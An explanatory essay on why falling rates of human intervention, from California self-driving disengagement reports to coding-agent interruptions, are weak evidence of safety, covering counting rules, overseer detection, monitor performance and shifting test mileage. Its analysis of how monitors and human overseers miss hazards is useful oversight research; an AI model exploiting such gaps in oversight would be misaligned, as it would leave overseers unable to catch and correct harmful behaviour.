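# Why falling rates of human intervention are weak evidence that an AI system is safe

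## What intervention rates measure and where they are used

An intervention rate is the number of times people stop, correct or take over from an AI system, divided by how much the system operates. It records what people did while they were watching, so it does not measure what the system would do unwatched, which a judgement about safety has to cover. Companies that test self-driving cars in California have reported such rates for years, and the makers of AI agents (programs that carry out a task by running code, calling other software or operating websites) now publish them too. Several of these rates have fallen steeply, and readers often take the fall as a sign that the system is getting safer.

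### Ways of stepping in

An *intervention* occurs when a person stops, corrects or takes over from an AI system while it is working. The *overseer* is the person watching the system, who may be a test driver, a remote operator, or the user of a coding agent such as Claude Code or Cursor, which edits and runs software for the user.

In road testing, a *disengagement* occurs when the test driver or the system itself switches off a vehicle's automated driving mode. Companies with Californian testing permits have had to report disengagements since 2014. The California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026) describes a disengagement as the safety driver taking control because of a technology failure or some other concern. The state's former reporting rule, the California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*,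 also required companies to report whether the technology, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger had initiated each one.

An *override* is narrower, because the person rejects or replaces one decision that the system has made or proposed, and the system carries on. The EU's AI Act separates the two powers for high-risk systems. In the European Commission's text of *Article 14*, overseers must be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to intervene in the system's operation or halt it with a stop button.

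An *escalation* is a request for human help or approval that the system itself sends. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, describes its process in *Advice, not control* (2026). About 70 remote staff are on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, and they do not watch the cars continuously. The driving software sends them a specific question and can use or discard their answer. Automated mode stays on throughout, so the exchange is not a disengagement.

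The table gives an everyday example of each. "Disengagement" strictly applies only to vehicles, and the coding column shows the nearest equivalent.

| | Test car | Coding agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disengagement by the overseer | The car drifts toward a row of traffic cones and the driver takes the wheel | The user presses the stop key halfway through a task and finishes the edit by hand |
| Disengagement by the system | A sensor fails, the software switches automated mode off and an alarm tells the driver to steer | The agent meets an error it cannot clear and ends its run, leaving the rest to the user |
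| Override | The car signals a lane change and the driver cancels it, leaving automated mode on | The agent proposes to delete a folder and the user refuses |
| Escalation | The software cannot tell whether a road is closed and sends a question to remote staff | The agent asks which of two database designs the user wants |

The categories overlap in practice. Many coding agents show a *permission prompt*, a message asking the user to approve a single action before the agent carries it out. The prompt is an escalation, and refusing it is an override. Definitions differ on whether approving the action counts as an intervention.

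### From a count to a rate

Any such rate has a numerator (the interventions), a denominator (the miles, hours, sessions or actions over which they happened) and a counting rule that decides which events go into the numerator. Xu (2026), in *AI Agent Systems*, gives two simple versions for agents. If an agent attempts $N$ tasks, and task $i$ takes $T_i$ steps, then

$$\text{InterventionRate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_i, \qquad \text{InterventionsPerStep} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} H_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} T_i}$$

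Xu leaves $h_i$ and $H_i$ undefined. $H_i$ is presumably the number of interventions during task $i$. $h_i$ could be that same number, which gives interventions per task, or it could equal 1 if anyone stepped in and 0 otherwise, which gives the share of tasks with an intervention.

The choice of unit can determine whether the intervention rate rises or falls. Suppose an agent does four tasks of 50 steps each, and its user steps in six times, always during the same task. That is 1.5 interventions per task and 0.03 per step, with a quarter of the tasks needing a person. The next month the user gives it four tasks of 200 steps each and steps in eight times. Interventions per task have risen by a third, to 2, while interventions per step have fallen by two thirds, to 0.01, and a company could truthfully publish either trend.

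The counting rule can change the intervention rate further. Xu counts manual approvals as interventions, along with corrections and rollbacks. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. At that rate, a hundred prompts count as a hundred interventions under Xu's rule, but only three under a rule that counts only refusals. For agents that operate websites, *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) counts each unbroken stretch of human control as one event, so a thirty-step takeover counts once, while thirty separate one-step corrections count thirty times. The paper also uses the ratio of human steps to agent steps, which would treat the two cases alike.

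Researchers also disagree about what the number is for. Xu lists it under "Safety and compliance", next to the rate of policy violations, and Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, repeat the formulas among the safety metrics in their survey. Other work treats it as a measure of cost or autonomy. *HAS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for people and agents working together, calls the human share of steps a descriptive measure of cost and intensity, and scores safety separately by checking whether the final state contains any unauthorised outcome. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) counts human interventions on successfully completed tasks as a measure of autonomy. Security there comes from an explicit policy, and agents need approval only for actions that break it. If the count falls while the policy stays fixed, the agent has found compliant ways to do more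 of the work, which is a gain in autonomy.

### Safety with and without the overseer

Calling a system safe enough to deploy means claiming an *upper bound* on its rate of severe harm. The true rate should not exceed this bound, at a stated level of confidence, in the conditions where people will use the system. A car company might claim with 95% confidence that its cars have fewer than one fatal crash per 100 million miles on the streets of a particular city. For a coding agent, the bound might be on how often it destroys data that nobody can restore during a session. The conditions are part of the claim because a bound that holds on dry suburban roads does not carry over to a snowbound city centre.

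Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) use "safety" more broadly in *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, a survey of robots that handle objects. They include states from which the robot cannot recover its task, as well as damage to objects. But they accept reliability as support for a safety claim only when someone ties it explicitly to fewer hazards, to avoiding unsafe states or to stopping failures from spreading.

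An upper bound also has to specify whether anyone is watching. A *hazard* is a situation that the system creates or mishandles and that could cause harm if nobody acts. Let $r$ be the number of hazards per mile, $d$ the *detection probability* (the chance that the overseer notices a hazard and acts in time) and $q$ the chance that a hazard ends in severe harm when nobody catches it. Then, roughly,

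$$\text{supervised risk} = r(1-d)\,q, \qquad \text{unsupervised risk} = r\,q$$

Take a car that produces one hazard every 10,000 miles, with a driver who catches 99 out of 100, and let one in a hundred of the uncaught hazards end in a severe crash. With the driver on board, that makes one severe crash per 100 million miles. Without the driver it is one per million. The software is identical in both cases, and the hundredfold difference is entirely the driver's work. (The model is crude. It assumes, for one thing, that the hazards a driver misses are no worse than the ones a driver catches.)

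A test programme shows how often vehicles crash with a driver supervising, but the decision to remove the driver depends on how often they would crash without one. In California, the disengagement figures also stop at about the point when the driver is removed, because the California DMV does not require companies to report disengagements for vehicles operating under deployment permits. Evidence about driverless operation then has to come from outcomes such as crashes. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports an independent study that found 1.28 crashes per million miles over roughly 50 million autonomous miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

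Published mileage does not always separate supervised from unsupervised driving. When Tesla announced in December 2026 that its robotaxis had covered 10 million autonomous miles, Kothari wrote in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that it was unclear whether the total combined the two. If it does, a low crash rate over those miles would partly reflect the performance of Tesla's human monitors.

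Human oversight of coding agents often ends gradually. Users turn off approval prompts for some actions and then for most, or the vendor changes the default. Anthropic has made auto mode, which lets Claude work longer without manual review, the default on several of its plans.

### Falling rates in the companies' own terms

Waymo reported 0.09 disengagements per 1,000 self-driven miles in California for 2018, or one every 11,017 miles, down from 0.18 per 1,000 in 2017. Although the rate halved, the number of disengagements rose from about 63 to about 110 because test mileage more than tripled, from 352,000 to 1.2 million miles.

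Waymo concluded from this that its cars were "getting better at recognizing and handling a wide variety of driving situations", including unusual ones. It did not offer the figure as a bound on crashes. In the same post, Waymo calls disengagements in new territory "actually a good thing", because each one exposes a problem for engineers to fix, and argues for a wider range of data "beyond disengagements alone". By August 2026 its cars had driven more than 200 million miles with no human driver, and Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) cites the company's safety data when it says that the cars are making roads safer.

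Outsiders have been more willing to judge the cars by the California reports. Consumer Watchdog, an American campaign group, acknowledged an improvement in an early batch of reports but concluded that the cars "simply aren't ready" to drive without people on board. One of the companies in that batch, the parts maker Delphi, recorded 178 disengagements in 3,125 miles, about one every 18 miles, for reasons that included construction zones, poor lane markings and a failure to detect a traffic light. A high rate is stronger evidence that a car isn't ready than a low rate is that it's safe. A car that needs a human to take over every 18 miles plainly can't drive without one, whereas a low rate might reflect a good car, an easy route or an inattentive driver.

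Cursor reports that about 7% of chats with its coding agent interrupt the user at least once in Auto-review mode, where a classifier checks the agent's actions. For comparison, it cites enterprise customers who had previously seen roughly 40% of actions blocked. These figures don't show how large the improvement was, because one is a share of chats and the other a share of actions, and a blocked action doesn't necessarily interrupt anyone.

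Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published two counts of human intervention that fell among its own staff. In December 2025 it compared a total of 200,000 internal Claude Code transcripts from February and August of that year. The average number of human turns per transcript fell from 6.2 to 4.1, while the estimated complexity of the tasks rose from 3.2 to 3.8 on a five-point scale. The company concluded that Claude "requires less oversight". The data show that engineers gave less input. It is a further inference that Claude required less, though the rise in task complexity gives it some support.

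The more widely useful source is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). It combines Claude Code sessions, which the company can follow from start to finish, with a random sample of 998,481 tool calls (single actions, such as running a command or sending an email) from the public interface on which outside customers build their own agents. Anthropic sees these calls one at a time and cannot reliably group them into sessions. Claude labeled the data for task complexity, success and human involvement. Privacy rules kept the researchers from inspecting the data by hand, so they checked the labels against internal data where they could. They found that Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none.

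Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per internal Claude Code session fell 39%, from 5.4 to 3.3. Over the same months, Claude Code's success rate on internal users' most challenging tasks doubled. Together, these trends make it hard to argue that interventions fell simply because staff had stopped caring whether the work was right. However, the success rate covers only the hardest of four classes of task, while the intervention figure is an average per session. The intervention figures also can't be combined with the earlier series, which gives 4.1 human turns per transcript for August 2025 rather than 5.4 interventions per session, so the two must be counting different things.

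Anthropic presented the fall as evidence about "independence and utility", not as proof that Claude Code was safe. It inferred that existing models could handle more autonomy than users were giving them. The reasons people gave for interrupting are consistent with that limited claim. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users stepped in to supply missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, because Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much in 17%, and to take the next step themselves in 7%. A faster model could be interrupted less often without being any less dangerous. The study measured risk separately by having Claude score the possible harm of each sampled tool call from 1 to 10 and judge whether the action could be undone. Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, but Anthropic cautioned that such averages can hide the riskiest deployments.

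## The argument from fewer interventions to safety, premise by premise

People often infer safety from a falling intervention count, though Anthropic did not do so from its own. The inference starts from a sensible premise, that serious accidents are too rare to count during testing while near-accidents happen much more often. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) gives this as the main rationale for the disengagement metric, before rejecting it. If accidents and near-accidents rise and fall together, testers can count near-accidents instead.

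*Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) relies on this idea. It takes an industry estimate that 2% to 8% of critical disengagements would have ended in a collision if nobody had stepped in, and applies it to a Waymo rate of one disengagement per 60,000 miles. That gives one potential accident every 750,000 to 3 million miles. Because the percentage is fixed, halving the disengagement rate would halve the estimated accident rate.

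That percentage is uncertain, though. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in a report for Dstl, the British defence ministry's research laboratory, cite simulations by Google and Waymo in which about one in five reported manual disengagements would have led to a collision. At that ratio, 60,000 miles per disengagement becomes one potential accident every 300,000 miles, a tenth of the most optimistic figure above. The two estimates cover different periods and different kinds of disengagement, so they needn't agree. Both count only situations in which somebody stepped in, which leaves out dangerous situations that nobody noticed.

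### Six premises

Written out in full, the argument is that people stepped in less often this year than last, so the system is less likely to cause severe harm, so it is safe enough to deploy. It needs six premises:

1. The *exposure* has stayed the same. Exposure is the amount and kind of operation over which a company counts events, including how difficult it is. A company that moves its test cars from city streets to motorways will probably see fewer disengagements from the same software.
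2. The counting rule, or *reporting threshold*, has stayed the same. A company that stops recording takeovers it considers unnecessary will report a lower rate with no change on the road.
3. Overseers detect hazards as well as they did before. Someone who has watched a system behave well for months may pay less attention to it.
4. Severe harm falls in step with interventions. Engineers may fix the frequent, mild problems behind most interventions and leave the rare, deadly ones in place.
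5. The trend holds for the current version. An update can introduce a fault that no earlier version had.
6. The level reached is low enough. The *residual risk*, meaning the rate of severe harm that remains after all improvements and safeguards, can fall by 90% and still be far too high.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues dispute the argument's premises about exposure and the link to severe harm. A car can drive many miles in light traffic without a disengagement and still be unsafe in a crowded city. They also expect that the relation between "almost an accident" and an accident will not hold in rare, difficult cases.

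Bloomfield and colleagues list other factors that could affect the Californian rates but aren't recorded in the public data. For example, drivers may come to trust a car more when its software hasn't changed, and a company may adjust the threshold at which the software hands over control. They think a company with full access to its own test data could deal with some of these problems by planning how many miles to drive in each environment and assessing how drivers' experience affects their takeovers. A reader with only the annual totals can't do either.

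Their figures show why the level matters as well as the trend. The lowest disengagement rate of any manufacturer in California fell from 195 per million miles in 2016 to 76 in 2019, a drop of 61%. If one in five of those 76 would have ended in a collision, that is about 15 potential collisions per million miles, roughly three times the 4.7 crashes per million miles that the report gives for US cars in 2018. The conversion is rough, since the one-in-five figure applies only to manual disengagements, but the 61% drop clearly wasn't enough to show that the cars were safe.

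### One number, four unknowns

A short formula shows what goes into a published rate. Let $h$ be the number of hazards per unit of exposure (the quantity with the symbol $r$ in the earlier formulas) and $d$, as before, the detection probability. Let $r$ now be the chance that an intervention ends up in the record, and $f$ the rate of unnecessary interventions, counting only those that somebody records. The intervention rate $R$ is then

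$$R = h \cdot d \cdot r + f, \qquad \text{missed hazards} = h(1-d)$$

The system produces $h$ hazards, the overseer catches a share $d$ of them, and a share $r$ of those catches reaches the log, along with the false alarms. $R$ excludes the hazards that the overseer misses.

Solving for the hazard rate gives $h = (R-f)/(d \cdot r)$, so nobody can calculate $h$ from $R$ without knowing the other three quantities. Suppose a company reports five interventions per 1,000 hours, one of them unnecessary, and records every intervention. The system might produce 5 hazards in that time, of which the overseer catches 80% and misses one, or 40, of which the overseer catches 10% and misses 36. A longer test doesn't help, because it only measures the product $h \cdot d$ more precisely.

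Researchers can estimate some of the unknowns by examining individual interventions. For *Disengagement Analysis and Field Tests of a Prototypical Open-Source Level 4 Autonomous Driving System* (2026), Seegert, Oefinger and colleagues drove a research van 236 km in mixed traffic near Munich and had an expert review the recordings of all 30 disengagements. In six (20%), the van had been driving safely and legally, and the driver had taken over out of caution, usually as the van approached an object that the software had already detected.

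At least eight more were deadlocks. In most of these, the van had stopped safely behind a stationary vehicle and couldn't find a way to continue without help, but nobody was in danger. If $f$ covers every intervention that averted no hazard, it accounts for nearly half of the total.

Some interruptions of coding agents are similar. Besides the users who wanted to take the next step themselves, 7% of interruptions in Anthropic's sample came from users who had enough help to continue alone, and 5% from users who had changed the requirements.

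Detection is harder to estimate. The Munich review estimates $f$ but not $d$, because it started from the disengagements and so could not find hazards to which the driver failed to react.

$d$ and $f$ are linked, so fewer false alarms may not be pure gain. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats monitoring as a signal detection task, in which the overseer searches for cues that something is wrong. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) explains that signal detection theory separates a person's sensitivity, the ability to tell signal from noise, from their criterion, the amount of evidence they need before they act. A driver who adopts a stricter criterion, with no loss of skill or eyesight, will take over needlessly less often and will also catch fewer real hazards, both of which lower $R$.

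### Zhao and colleagues on disengagement data

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, conclude for similar reasons that the disengagement rate "is not a safety indicator". Whether the car hands over control or the driver takes it, safety depends on the driver reacting quickly and correctly, so human error adds noise to the data in both directions.

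The false positives, $f$ in the notation above, are interventions that safety didn't require. A driver may take over because they doubt the car can handle an unfamiliar traffic pattern or because the ride is uncomfortable. The false negatives, which fall within $h(1-d)$, are dangerous situations that neither the car nor the driver recognises and that by luck cause no harm. A reviewer can find the false positives in the log afterwards, but not the false negatives, which leave no entry.

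If $d$, $r$ and $f$ stayed constant, every fall in $R$ would reflect a fall in $h$, even if the level of $R$ meant little. This is the best case for reading anything into a falling rate. Zhao and colleagues argue that these factors don't stay constant, because drivers' ability to supervise changes as the software improves. They expect better software to make drivers less aware of their surroundings and less ready to believe that they need to step in. On this account, an improvement in $h$ tends to lower $d$.

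They therefore call it wrong and potentially dangerous to treat the intervention rate as an indicator of safety. Doing so can mislead, and it rewards companies for improving the rate rather than safety.

Disengagement data are still useful. Many disengagements are near misses, which help engineers correct flaws before they cause an accident and judge how far a system is from its safety target. The trend also helps in planning future road tests. To use it in a safety argument, someone would have to remove the spurious events from the logs, add the missing ones, and assess how the driving software, the drivers and the car's safety subsystems affect one another as they change.

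### A falling rate with more missed hazards

The example in the table shows how far $R$ and the missed hazards can diverge. It covers a first year and two possible second years, with figures per 1,000 hours of operation. The company records every intervention, so $r = 1$.

| Per 1,000 hours | First year | Second year, same system | Second year, better system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hazards, $h$ | 10 | 10 | 6 |
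| Detection probability, $d$ | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Unnecessary interventions, $f$ | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Intervention rate, $R$ | 11 | 5 | 4 |
| Missed hazards, $h(1-d)$ | 1 | 6 | 3 |

The intervention rate falls by 55% even though the system is unchanged and just as hazardous as before. The overseer has become less alert, or more reluctant to step in, and now misses six hazards for every one missed before.

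With the better system, the engineers have removed four hazards in ten, but the intervention rate drops by 64%, which overstates the improvement. If the company keeps the overseer, more hazards get through than before, because the overseer still misses three times as many as in the first year. The better system is an improvement if the company removes the overseer, since six hazards then go uncaught instead of the ten that would have with the old system. An outsider sees only a fall from 11 to 5 or from 11 to 4, and can't tell the two cases apart.

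These examples use steep drops in detection to make the effect easy to see. Smaller drops also matter when the overseer starts out good at detecting hazards. If $d$ falls from 0.9 to 0.8 and $f$ from 2 to 1 while $h$ stays at 10, the intervention rate falls from 11 to 9, but the number of missed hazards doubles from 1 to 2.

The number of missed hazards equals the number caught multiplied by $(1-d)/d$, where $d$ is the probability that the overseer detects a hazard. At a detection probability of 0.9, the overseer misses one hazard for every nine caught, and at 0.4, three for every two. If detection fell from 0.9 to 0.4, the number of hazards caught would have to fall by a factor of 13.5 for the number missed to stay the same.

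*Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) describes a simulated case of this kind, with an automatic monitor in place of a human overseer. A neural network drove a simulated car through a town, and a separate program used laser-scanner data to brake when it detected an imminent collision. The researchers saved the network at five stages of its training and ran each version through 2,400 scenarios without the monitor. They then replayed the runs with the monitor on to see which crashes it would have prevented.

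Between the second and fifth versions, in traffic with twice the default number of vehicles, the crashes that the network would have caused by itself fell from 0.69 to 0.51 per kilometre. The share that the monitor prevented also fell, from 75% to 60%. Successful interventions, the product of the two, therefore fell by 41%, while crashes with the monitor running rose by 18%.

The monitor ran the same program throughout, so inattention can't explain the result. The better network had learned to avoid many of the situations the monitor handled well, so a larger share of the remaining hazards were ones the monitor handled badly. Detection probability therefore depends on both the overseer and the system, and a company can't measure it once, on an early version, and assume it still applies to later ones.

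Terrosi and colleagues offer this as proof that the effect can occur, and make no claim about how common it is. Their car crashed unrealistically often, every few kilometres. The complete car did become safer over training as a whole, from the first version to the fifth.

### How weak the evidence is

None of this makes a falling rate worthless. Safe systems usually do show one, and seeing it should raise anyone's confidence a little. How much depends on the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of seeing a fall if the system is safe, divided by the probability of seeing one if it is unsafe. A ratio of 1 means the fall is no evidence at all, and one slightly above 1 makes it weak evidence. Bayes's theorem then gives

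$$\frac{P(\text{safe} \mid \text{fall})}{P(\text{unsafe} \mid \text{fall})} = \frac{P(\text{fall} \mid \text{safe})}{P(\text{fall} \mid \text{unsafe})} \times \frac{P(\text{safe})}{P(\text{unsafe})}$$

Suppose the intervention rate would fall with probability 0.9 if a system were safe and 0.6 if it were unsafe, and that someone gives the system a 20% chance of being safe before seeing the figures. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so seeing a fall raises the odds that the system is safe from 0.25 to 0.375, and the probability from 20% to about 27%.

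Applied to 100 systems, the same calculation gives 20 safe systems, 18 of which have falling intervention rates, and 80 unsafe systems, 48 of which do too. Of the 66 systems with falling rates, 18 are safe, or 27%.

Kass and Raftery's *Bayes Factors* (1995), a standard statistical reference, gives a rough scale for ratios of this kind, adapted from the statistician Harold Jeffreys. On this scale, a ratio between 1 and 3.2 is "not worth more than a bare mention".

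The values 0.9 and 0.6 are illustrative, and a defender of the metric could fairly ask why unsafe systems should show a fall so often. This is partly because the first three premises can fail. Easier miles, stricter counting or less alert overseers can lower any system's rate. A company's figures would be more persuasive if it ruled these out. If it could lower the 0.6 to 0.1, the likelihood ratio would be 9 and the probability of safety would rise from 20% to 69%.

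Counting interventions more accurately would probably not be enough to show that a system is safe. A falling rate shows that the system is improving, but whether it is safe enough depends on how well it performs now. Most systems under development are improving, including those that are nowhere near ready. Even with honest counting and attentive drivers, a car that has gone from terrible to bad will show a real fall in interventions almost as reliably as one that has gone from good to excellent.

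Weak evidence can accumulate over several years, but only if each year's fall is independent evidence, given whether the system is safe. Five annual falls with a ratio of 1.5 each would then multiply to about 7.6 and raise the 20% to 65%. But a single cause could produce all five falls, such as drivers trusting the system more each year or a company steadily moving its tests to easier roads. The later falls would then add little to the first.

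### Why many interventions count for more than few

With the same illustrative figures, a rate that does not fall is more informative than one that does. A fall multiplies the odds that the system is safe by only 1.5. The absence of a fall has probability 0.1 if the system is safe and 0.4 if it is unsafe, so it divides those odds by four and lowers the probability of safety from 20% to about 6%.

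The level of the rate is asymmetric in the same way, as Delphi's one disengagement every 18 miles illustrated, and the formula supplies the reason. Needed interventions in the record amount to $R - f$, which equals $h \cdot d \cdot r$. Since $d$ and $r$ are probabilities and can't exceed 1,

$$h \geq R - f$$

Nine needed interventions per 1,000 hours therefore mean at least nine hazards per 1,000 hours, within sampling error, regardless of how alert the overseer was or how the company kept its records. The true hazard rate could be higher, and the rate of needed interventions sets no upper limit on it.

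The Munich van shows how much a lower bound can establish. Twice in 236 km, the connection between software and vehicle failed while the van was steering, and it nearly hit the edge of the road. Two events are a small sample, but a vehicle ready to drive unattended would have to go vastly further between such failures.

Only interventions that averted a hazard count toward the floor. A nervous driver can produce a high rate by taking over needlessly, and that rate is little evidence about the car. The floor also applies only to the version tested, since engineers may later fix the faults that the interventions exposed.

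An intervention rate can put an upper limit on the hazard rate only when combined with other information. If a company could show that its overseers catch at least 80% of hazards and that it records every intervention, then four needed interventions per 1,000 hours would imply at most five hazards per 1,000 hours, allowing for sampling error. The company would need evidence for both claims from outside the intervention log, such as a review of footage in which nobody stepped in. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, the public Californian data contained only the miles driven and very basic information about each disengagement.

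## Which miles and tasks are counted

Inferring safety from a falling intervention rate assumes that the mix of work stays the same. The rate is an average over everything the system did, so it falls when easy work makes up more of the total. If the shift is large enough, the rate falls even if the system gets worse at every kind of work.

### A lower total from two higher rates

A hypothetical company tests its cars on easy and hard roads over two years. Its drivers are equally alert in both years and it counts interventions the same way, so the intervention rate on each kind of road reflects how well the cars drive.

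| | Easy roads | Hard roads | All roads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First year: miles | 50,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| First year: expected interventions | 5 | 50 | 55 |
| First year: rate per 1,000 miles | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Second year: miles | 90,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Second year: expected interventions | 10.8 | 12 | 22.8 |
| Second year: rate per 1,000 miles | 0.12 | 1.20 | 0.23 |

The cars needed a fifth more interventions per mile on both kinds of road, yet the overall rate fell by 59%. Statisticians call this *Simpson's paradox*, in which a trend that holds within every group disappears or reverses in the combined data.

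The overall rate is a weighted average,

$$R = \sum_k w_k R_k$$

where $R_k$ is the rate on road type $k$ and $w_k$ is that type's share of the miles. Hard roads had a weight of 0.5 in the first year and 0.1 in the second. If the cars had performed exactly as before, that shift alone would have cut the overall rate to 0.19. So they could have become 2.9 times worse on both kinds of road before the overall rate rose at all.

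A much smaller shift can also hide a problem. Moving about 10,000 of the 50,000 hard miles to easy roads would have offset the 20% deterioration and left the overall rate at 0.55.

### Miles missing from the Californian record

In California, whole categories of driving are added to or dropped from the figures, mainly because the reports exclude driving under deployment permits, which companies need for a commercial service.

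Reported test miles in California fell from 9.1 million in 2023 to 4.5 million in 2024. Waymo's shift from testing to deployment probably explains only part of the fall, though SFCTA's *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework* (2025), a proposal from San Francisco's transport authority, gives it as the likely reason. Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors, drove about 2.65 million of the 2023 miles, according to The Robot Report's *Autonomous vehicles drove more than 9M miles in California in 2023* (2024). The state suspended Cruise's permits in October 2023, and according to *Autonomous vehicle testing in California dropped 50%. Here's why* (2025) the company never tested there again. The loss of Cruise's miles accounts for 58% of the fall. The California DMV reported that the total was back above 9 million by 2025.

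Meanwhile, the driving not covered by the reports grew. IIHS, a road-safety institute funded by American insurers, puts Waymo's 2024 driverless mileage at 13.5 million in San Francisco and 5.03 million in Los Angeles. The total is about four times the test mileage that all companies in the state reported.

The gap can distort any statistic that uses the test mileage. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) divides the number of incidents involving autonomous vehicles by test miles driven in California. The raw count rises very slightly over time and the rate per mile falls, though neither trend is statistically significant. Test mileage peaked at 1.05 million miles in August 2023. By September 2025, the state's driverless taxis were carrying passengers for nearly five million miles a month, according to Our World in Data's *Track driverless taxi usage in California*.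 If the incidents include those taxis but the mileage doesn't, the rate for recent years will be too high.

*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes how the company enters a new place. People first drive the cars manually, then the software drives with a trained operator on board, and the operator leaves only once Waymo has judged the cars ready to drive there alone. Deployment therefore also tends to remove places the cars have mastered from the disengagement reports, while new places stay in, which pushes the rate up. If the company in the example had deployed its cars on easy roads and tested only on hard ones, its rate would have risen from 0.55 to 1.0 with no change in the cars.

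Counting test miles without a driver lowers the disengagement rate. The state's totals include these miles, but Juliussen (2024) notes in *California DMV Disengagement Report 2023* that companies report few disengagements for them, since only hardware and software faults can cause one. For 2023 Waymo reported 212 disengagements, 3.67 million miles with a safety driver and 1.19 million without. The Robot Report's figure of 17,311 miles per disengagement uses only the miles with a driver. Adding the driverless miles would raise it by about a third, to 22,919. Cruise drove 78% of its test miles that year without a driver and reported no disengagements, but in October one of its cars struck and dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco.

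The California reports also leave out tests in other states. In 2017 Waymo almost halved its autonomous driving on Californian roads while it expanded testing in Texas, Washington and Arizona, according to Claims Journal (2018). Sherwood News points out that a company could drive easy miles in California and do its more complicated testing in other states.

### Waymo's rate from 2017 to 2025

These effects are hard to separate in Waymo's record. The 2019 figures below come from *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators*, the 2020 and 2021 figures from *Fewer robot cars are driving more miles in California* (Hawkins, 2022), and the 2025 figures from Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*. The 2023 row includes only miles driven with a safety driver.

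| Reporting year | Test miles | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2017 | 352,000 | about 63 | 0.18 |
| 2018 | 1.2 million | about 110 | 0.09 |
| 2019 | 1.45 million | 110 | 0.076 |
| 2020 | 628,838 | 21 | 0.033 |
| 2021 | 2.3 million | 292 | 0.126 |
| 2023 | 3.67 million | 212 | 0.058 |
| 2025 | 3.35 million | 174 | 0.052 |

Up to 2020 this looks like steady progress, but the rate then nearly quadrupled in a year. Waymo attributed the rise to a new vehicle, the electric Jaguar I-Pace. Templeton (2022), in *California Disengagement Reports tell us a little more*, adds that Waymo had also shifted its operations from Silicon Valley to San Francisco, where driving is much more complex. The two changes came together, so their effects can't be separated using these figures. IDTechEx, a market research firm, speculated that the city's dense traffic, cyclists and pedestrians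 may have caused the rise. Waymo (2022) describes testing in San Francisco by day and night and in various weather, including among the pedestrians and road closures of Valencia Street on a Saturday night.

Exposure may also partly explain the low point in 2020. Waymo drove less than half as far that year as in 2019. Lockdowns took many test cars off the road, and those still driving probably met lighter traffic.

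Waymo's figure in this series was 56% worse in 2025 than in 2020, but it is more plausible that the test fleet was doing a different job than that the cars had deteriorated. In 2020 the company had no driverless service in California. By June 2026, according to Waymo, its cars had driven 82 million miles without a driver in the San Francisco Bay Area and 67 million in Los Angeles.

The state's data files can't be used to calculate separate disengagement rates for different types of road. They give a date, location and cause for each disengagement, but mileage only by vehicle and month, according to *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (2021). Kohanpour, Davoodi and Shaaban (2025), in *Trends in Autonomous Vehicle Performance*, found that 82% of the disengagements in their data, mostly from 2019 to 2022, happened on streets and 18% on highways.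 If the cars drove equally far on each, the rate per mile was about 4.5 times as high on streets, but if 82% of the miles were on streets, the two rates were the same.

### Easier routes and harder ones

In 2020 Kyle Vogt, Cruise's co-founder and its chief technology officer at the time, wrote that companies "carefully curate demo routes, avoid urban areas with cyclists and pedestrians" and limit the manoeuvres their cars attempt, all to keep disengagements down. His post is quoted in Jalopnik's *Cruise CTO Says Safety Reporting For Self-Driving Cars Is Broken*.

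The quoted passage is about demonstration rides and names no company. Jalopnik extended the accusation to testing. Vogt also had a stake in the argument, since Cruise was testing in San Francisco and got no credit for that under a plain rate.

Companies have an incentive to test on easy miles, even if nobody acts on it deliberately. *We should be worried about road testing safety metrics, not disengagements* (2020) contrasts circling an empty block at 4 a.m. in beautiful weather with driving across all 446 bridges in Pittsburgh during a blizzard. A mile counts the same in both cases, so a company that starts testing in rain should expect its disengagement rate to go up that week. Waymo's move into San Francisco suggests that companies don't always act on this incentive.

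A small experiment at the University of California, San Diego comes close to isolating the effect of harder driving conditions on intervention rates. *Autonomous Vehicle Benchmarking using Unbiased Metrics* (Paz, Lai and colleagues, 2020) describes an autonomous mail cart that ran on two campus routes, with the same safety driver making every intervention. The cart averaged 414 metres between interventions in the summer and 283 metres in the autumn, a 46% increase in interventions per kilometre. The researchers attribute the difference to traffic and crowds as students moved in and classes began. They don't rule out that software updates contributed, but the busier conditions could explain the increase even if the cart had not got worse.

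The same doubt applies when the Californian figures get worse. Nuro's average fell from 2,044 miles per disengagement in 2024 to 646 in 2025. Consumer Watchdog treated this as a sign that the company's driving system, which Uber plans to use in a robotaxi, wasn't ready. The low 2025 figure may support that conclusion, if the interventions were needed. The decline adds less, because the totals don't show whether Nuro's cars drove worse or moved to harder roads.

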